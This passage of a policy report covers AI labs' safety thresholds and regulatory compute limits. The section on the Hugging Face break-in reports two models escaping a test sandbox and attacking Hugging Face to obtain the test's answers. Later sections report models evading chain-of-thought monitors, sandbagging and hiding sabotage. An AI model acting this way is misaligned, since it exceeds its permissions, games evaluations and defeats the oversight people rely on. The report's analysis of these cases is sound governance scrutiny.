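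The estimates soon came very close to the limit. The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which reviewed that part of the report and had access to the full text, thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In the example above, this would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

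No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Both the number and the cause were disputed. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the faster progress of 2025, but it also believed that AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the ability of its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. Anthropic reported that the results of METR's tests were consistent with this. In the card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic again said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A few days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argued that Anthropic could not be confident in its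 judgment after such an estimate. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, but thezvi considered the two models reasonably close in ability.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold after all. In the first version, from 26 October, it had warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third version it said it had based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

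Zinner points out that the decision does not contradict the previous day's system card, which judged a single model. The policy also allows the decision, because it applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. It makes sense to count expectations because benchmarks show how fast research was going when the company built the models, so a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will react too late.

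A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. It also prevented METR from publishing forecasts about future models, to avoid helping competitors. METR can see more than the public, but it can't test a prediction about an unfinished model.

The announcement fits Karnofsky's claim that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold if the admission does not force it to stop. But the models had also improved, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so the announcement doesn't prove the claim. The admission has weaker consequences than it would have had under the old policy. Anthropic plans to record and monitor all its critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. A future Risk Report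 will now need an external review if its public version leaves out too much.

Anthropic then chose to slow down somewhat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

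## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity thresholds

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to pause. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached its Critical level of cyberattack ability, and in September 2026 it announced that one had. By then it had stopped some of its work and continued the rest. Whether it kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began and what could end it. An earlier dispute, about the lower High level, also depended on wording and became an early test of a California law.

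### What OpenAI promised at each level

The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The cybersecurity definitions use a few technical terms. An exploit is a way of using a flaw in software to attack a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. A hardened target is a system that its owner has strengthened against attack.

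| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against misaligned behavior before using it internally on a large scale |
| Critical | With no human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

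Neither definition contains a number. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It adds that AI might make human hackers far more effective long before automating their work.

OpenAI first runs automated proxy tests, and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. People then make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. A Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can act without it. The leaders also make the final decision, which the board may reverse. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

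### A precautionary rating in February 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition but could not rule it out. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution over biological weapons in May 2025.

The rating was based on three tests: finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out complete attacks on a simulated network. The model passed 12 of 15 network scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. Passing a scenario required only one success in 16 attempts. The networks also lacked the active defenses of a hardened target, although the definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI therefore considered good results on all three tests necessary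 but not sufficient for a High rating.

OpenAI said the predecessor had not been consistent enough to count as High, but the two models scored 90% and 87% on the consistency test. Each model attempted 34 challenges three times, so the scores differ by about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. If this test decided the ratings, the models were rated differently because of a difference too small to measure reliably.

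### The argument about long-range autonomy

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that the High rating required. The group said OpenAI had not protected against misaligned behavior, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 10 February 2026).

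OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had already explained this in a note in the system card and promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

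The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. Its entry for High cyber ability includes the words "in conjunction with" where OpenAI describes the danger of a model that gets around its monitoring. A separate entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any field. This requirement would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating alone already required the safeguards.

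But the critics have the better reading. The High cyber entry's required safeguards include protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. An appendix gives five claims that OpenAI can use to show it has met this requirement. One is that the model can't act autonomously, supported by evaluations of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement, there would be no reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. The most natural reading is that the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI could meet it by showing that the model lacked autonomy.

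OpenAI did not have a good way to show this. It wrote in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line. Other evidence in the card was mixed:

- OpenAI thought the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.
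- The security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any challenge in its own test of multi-stage attacks.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made in its defense.

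OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the High cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards, because it had no evidence of the relevant autonomy. A consistent precautionary rule would have required both sets of safeguards.

OpenAI monitored how its own staff used the model and believed the results showed that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring only reviewed actions after they had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safety of internal use. On the critics' reading, OpenAI probably fell short of its own framework.

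### California's law and who can enforce it

The complaint mattered legally because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make misleading statements about whether they comply. According to Nolan, it concerns catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention or escaping its developer's control.

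Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it as needed and be honest about it. The law can therefore make a vague voluntary promise legally binding without making it clearer.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's own investigations, considers this too small to deter a company valued at $730 billion. It is proportional to fining a household worth $730,000 one dollar. Bad publicity or a finding that the company misled the public could cost it much more.

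California also has no routine way to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The Codex complaint followed that pattern, since it began when a watchdog read a public document. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. When she wrote about the dispute again in July, she reported no official decision.

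Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. The Attorney General can sue afterwards, but a court would then have to decide what the framework required, possibly months after people started using the model.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), examines how California could carry out the law. Companies would design their own protections and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies would check the claims. According to the report, the state needs more people and organizations able to evaluate AI to do this, as well as enough information about serious incidents. It must also decide how detailed frameworks should be. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and a California state agency.

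In the Codex case, one more sentence of detail could have settled whether autonomy mattered. Access to internal documents would also have helped. OpenAI's framework requires written reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and a record of the advisory group's reasoning. An official with access to these could check whether OpenAI had applied the autonomy condition before the release or only thought of it when it noticed the problem.

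In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and Europe, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would continue to include practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. This may make the promise to halt at Critical harder to enforce in court. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but by July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

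### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased model. During a cybersecurity test, they used a zero-day exploit to escape an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Nolan (2026) gives this account in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*. METR later examined the models' behavior.

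Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston thought so on "a plain reading", but saw how OpenAI could disagree, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in were serious enough. He suggested that a model might have to gain control of the kernel, the core of an operating system, to qualify.

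The phrase can be read as requiring evidence that a model can exploit flaws at every level of severity, from minor to most serious. It can also mean that the model can exploit flaws whatever their severity, in which case a few serious attacks might be enough to infer the rest. The definition also refers to "many" systems, and the break-in involved only a few. On the stricter reading, a model could carry out a dangerous attack and still not meet the definition.

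A model can also qualify as Critical, with no stated severity requirement, if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The break-in fits this description better, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. It is still unclear whether the attack was new enough and whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened. The definition also describes a single model, while two took part in the break-in, and it is unclear whether either could have done it alone.

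OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. It later said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. It also called a different model, Astra, the first it had rated Critical, so it evidently never gave that rating to the unreleased model in the break-in. OpenAI doesn't explain why in its public statements.

The incident also revived the argument about autonomy. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI could reply that its framework requires those safeguards only for "large-scale internal deployment", and that a test doesn't qualify. But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored.

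### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in the break-in. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. It said these steps would ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", whereas its framework uses "further development" for what OpenAI must halt.

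OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several separate pauses:

- Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code and then reviewed each type of work separately.
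- It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type was false.

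The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI designated the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

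That last result is close to the evidence Johnston said in July might be missing. Whether a browser, an operating system and some related software count as "many" critical systems is still a matter of judgment. OpenAI did not say which part of the definition Astra met. Its summary for general readers matches the part about exploits but leaves out "of all severity levels", which suggests the company no longer considered the phrase a serious obstacle.

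On the same day, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test where models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task, Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for a Critical model, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to failing.

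OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in one of the safeguards, monitoring, which partly relies on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI responded that it had seen this mostly when it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.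 That is a reason to expect less misbehavior, but monitoring is still needed to catch the rest.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

The framework doesn't specify whether the duty to halt begins when a model has the ability, when OpenAI can't rule it out, or when OpenAI formally decides that the model has it. Whether OpenAI has complied depends on which of these applies.

| Start of the duty to halt | What OpenAI did | Whether it kept the promise |
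|---|---|---|
| By July, when a model in the break-in was Critical, if the critics are right | Paused some training and research work after the break-in | Probably not, because other development continued |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra | Paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls | Only if those controls already met a Critical standard |
| 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | Had put safeguards in place that it considered sufficient | Yes, if those safeguards met a Critical standard |

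OpenAI's account fits the last row best. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and rated the model Critical once it had enough evidence. The framework partly supports this account, since it leaves the decision that a model has crossed a threshold to the company's own process. But if the duty begins only when OpenAI makes that decision, the company can postpone the duty by taking longer to decide.

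The date of 7 August fits OpenAI's earlier conduct better. In February, the company applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out High ability. By the same rule, it should have begun the halt when it could not rule out Critical ability, but it did not stop all work on Astra.

OpenAI could still argue that it had met the condition for resuming. Read literally, its promise requires a halt only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it specified new controls on 7 August. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying them is not enough. OpenAI didn't claim in its August announcements that it had met a Critical standard. It came closest to describing such a standard on 1 September, when it wrote that its protections must "robustly" prevent misuse and "rapidly" detect and contain dangerous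 actions by the model. It set no general threshold for either.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI did not invoke this provision in its August and September announcements about Astra.

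During the pauses, OpenAI still held back its largest training run and used a lot of computing power for monitoring, so the promise may have influenced its decisions even though the company didn't follow it exactly. The break-in is an equally plausible cause of the pauses, because it would have given any company a strong reason to stop and repair its systems.

### A framework under revision

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it designated Astra two weeks later, it used the 2025 definitions. The missing update helps explain the dispute, since a new version could have stated what a Critical standard required before OpenAI had to apply one.

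OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the company's newer practices. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It believes frontier models should train without live internet access.

The company also said it was holding back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can check a delayed release more easily than a halt in development, because they can see whether a model is on sale but have to take OpenAI's word for which training runs it has stopped.

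## Limits set in training compute in Europe and California

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a model can do, so people can dispute whether a model has crossed them. Lawmakers in Europe and California instead set thresholds in training compute, which a developer can count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model, and it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which a computer doing a billion operations a second would take about 300 million years to reach. California's SB 53 has one at 10²⁶ FLOP.

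### What crossing each line triggers

Both thresholds trigger legal duties, but neither caps the size of a model. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP if it fulfils those duties.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

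| Training compute | Where it applies | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ FLOP | EU | A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must have a copyright policy, summarize the training data and, unless the model is open-source, document it for regulators and customers. |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt. |
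| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | California | The model counts as a frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. |

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. This gives the first formula:

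training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the European threshold but about a third of the Californian one. The Austrian regulator RTR put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model of similar size, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

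The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many newer models don't. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Someone who mistakenly used 671 billion would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

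The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data. The table shows three invented training runs, each lasting 70 days on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Utilization | 4,000 chips | 15,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
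|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

At 40% utilization, the run on 15,000 chips matches the training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model. If an outsider knew only that utilization was between 20% and 50%, their highest estimate of a run's compute would be 2.5 times their lowest. This wouldn't matter for the middle run, because every estimate falls between the two thresholds. But utilization must be above about 41% for the smallest run to cross the European threshold or for the largest to cross the Californian one.

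One of the European Commission's own examples is just as sensitive to the assumed utilization. The Commission assumed 50% utilization for an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours and got about 10²³ FLOP. The unrounded figure, 1.08 × 10²³, is slightly above the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. At 45% utilization, it would have been below the threshold.

### What a European provider has to report

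A provider can measure utilization from its own records, so the AI Act relies on self-reporting. *Article 52* of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Providers plan their chip use in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the actual total. A notification gives the amount to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it.

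Providers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With an estimate of 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the upper end of that range is over the threshold. Given the permitted error, the true value is certain to be under the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10²⁴. The guidelines set no guard band, so a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest figure. European car makers had a similar but much smaller allowance when they could declare emissions up to 4% below the measured figure.

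The total also depends on which operations count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, but it makes several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning that change the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (AI-made) training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer discards | Yes |
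| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learns | No |

Generating synthetic data can add a lot to a model's training compute. Each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. That is 80% of the European threshold, and all of it counts even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the text.

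The exception for parent models has the opposite effect. A company can train a very large model and then use it to teach a small one, a technique called distillation. The small model may stay under the threshold even though much of its ability comes from the compute spent on its parent.

If the provider trains its model further after release, that compute is added to the total. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large. Much smaller ones can still be dangerous, for example if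 they undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can accept the compute count and still argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason, and it may submit test results or forecasts as evidence. The European Commission says that the burden of proof is on the provider and that safeguards are not a valid argument, because a model with safeguards still has risks to manage. The provider must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its case.

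The comparison with the most advanced models changes as those models improve, so a model denied an exemption from the classification one year might get one the next. An exemption can end if the facts behind it change or the provider's information proves misleading.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. These procedures let the Commission correct mistakes in both directions, but they require the parties to argue about what a model can do, which counting compute was meant to avoid. California's law has no comparable procedure for individual models.

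### What the AI Office can demand

The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

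Documents are more useful than evaluations for checking a compute figure, because testing a finished model can't show how many operations went into training it. The AI Office can also interview employees, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

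The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models on other companies during tests. The reported requests concern security, copyright and incidents, not disputed compute figures.

It was also unclear whether the AI Office could act on the break-in at Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The office's safety unit had only about 40 staff, according to the same article. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which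 had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Why outsiders can only guess

The public doesn't see the compute figures that providers send to the European Commission, because they are submitted through a confidential platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it may protect trade secrets, and EU law doesn't require the list to include compute. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute either.

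Outsiders therefore make their own estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses the same two formulas where it can. For open models such as Llama, the developer often publishes the number of parameters and tokens. For closed models, researchers use other evidence, such as how many chips the company had and how long it trained the model. Without that evidence, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. This method is weak because it assumes the new model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the others did.

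Companies have published no official training compute figures for closed models in the class of GPT-4 or Gemini, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The newest models are even harder to estimate because developers now spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, which an estimate based only on the size of the original training text would miss. If an outsider's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true value could be from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the outsider couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the European threshold.

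### A proxy that is getting weaker

Even a perfect count of training compute would not measure how dangerous a model is. Compute became a popular proxy because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, but that relationship has become less reliable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning.

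Training methods are also becoming more efficient. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about an eighth as much two years later, well below the European threshold.

Models can also do better by computing for longer when someone uses them. A model may fail to solve a hard problem in a minute but solve it in an hour, with the same training compute. Neither threshold counts computation during ordinary use.

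Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look, not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The European Commission likewise calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure for now. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model is at least partly trained. The filter also spares small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless.

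This is a good defense of the European law, since the Commission can exempt a harmless large model or add a dangerous small one. It works less well for California, where the law doesn't cover a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable it is. A state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

A fixed compute threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. Raising it would reduce the regulatory burden but also exempt capable models trained with less compute. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it.

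The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so "when necessary" (ai-act-law.eu). Its research arm examined such thresholds in a set of six studies on AI models (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

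### Checking compute without trusting the developer

The AI Office can ask for a company's records, but a dishonest company could alter them. Researchers have proposed several ways to check compute independently, often for future treaties between rival states.

The simplest way to check a limit on training compute is to inspect data centers. Large ones are hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 40,000 chips need 56 megawatts, roughly as much as 45,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI already uses them to track large sites. This is cheap and reveals how much computing a site could do, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

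Inspectors could learn more from records kept by the chips. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and a secret training run uses 40,000 of them, or 4%. If every chip kept a record that nobody could alter, an inspector who checked 100 chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one from the secret run (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). But this works only if the inspector knows where all the chips are, since a random sample can't include chips the country has hidden.

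The inspector could then have part of the declared training repeated to see whether it produces the same changes in the model. The hypothetical run on 15,000 chips took about 25 million chip-hours, or about $50 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so repeating 1% of it would cost about $500,000. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than the price, because the inspector would need access to the model and its training data. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the inspector would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

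A more ambitious proposal would build the reporting into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, describes a small additional processor that monitors an AI chip, inside a case that protects both from tampering. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model, or stop the run when it reached the limit. This was only a design. Chip makers would have to change their hardware, and older chips without the processor would stay in use for years.

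Chip makers may find it easier to report where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The bill is meant to prevent smuggling. A chip's location doesn't show how much computing it has done, but it could help inspectors find the chips whose records they want to check.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. Many of the technologies, however, had yet to be built or properly tested. Some of the six approaches depend on people, such as employees who report violations, rather than on devices. The AI Office already has a confidential channel for such reports, and an employee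 who has seen the training records could reveal a false compute figure without any new hardware.

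## The 2026 promises of outside audits for AI developers

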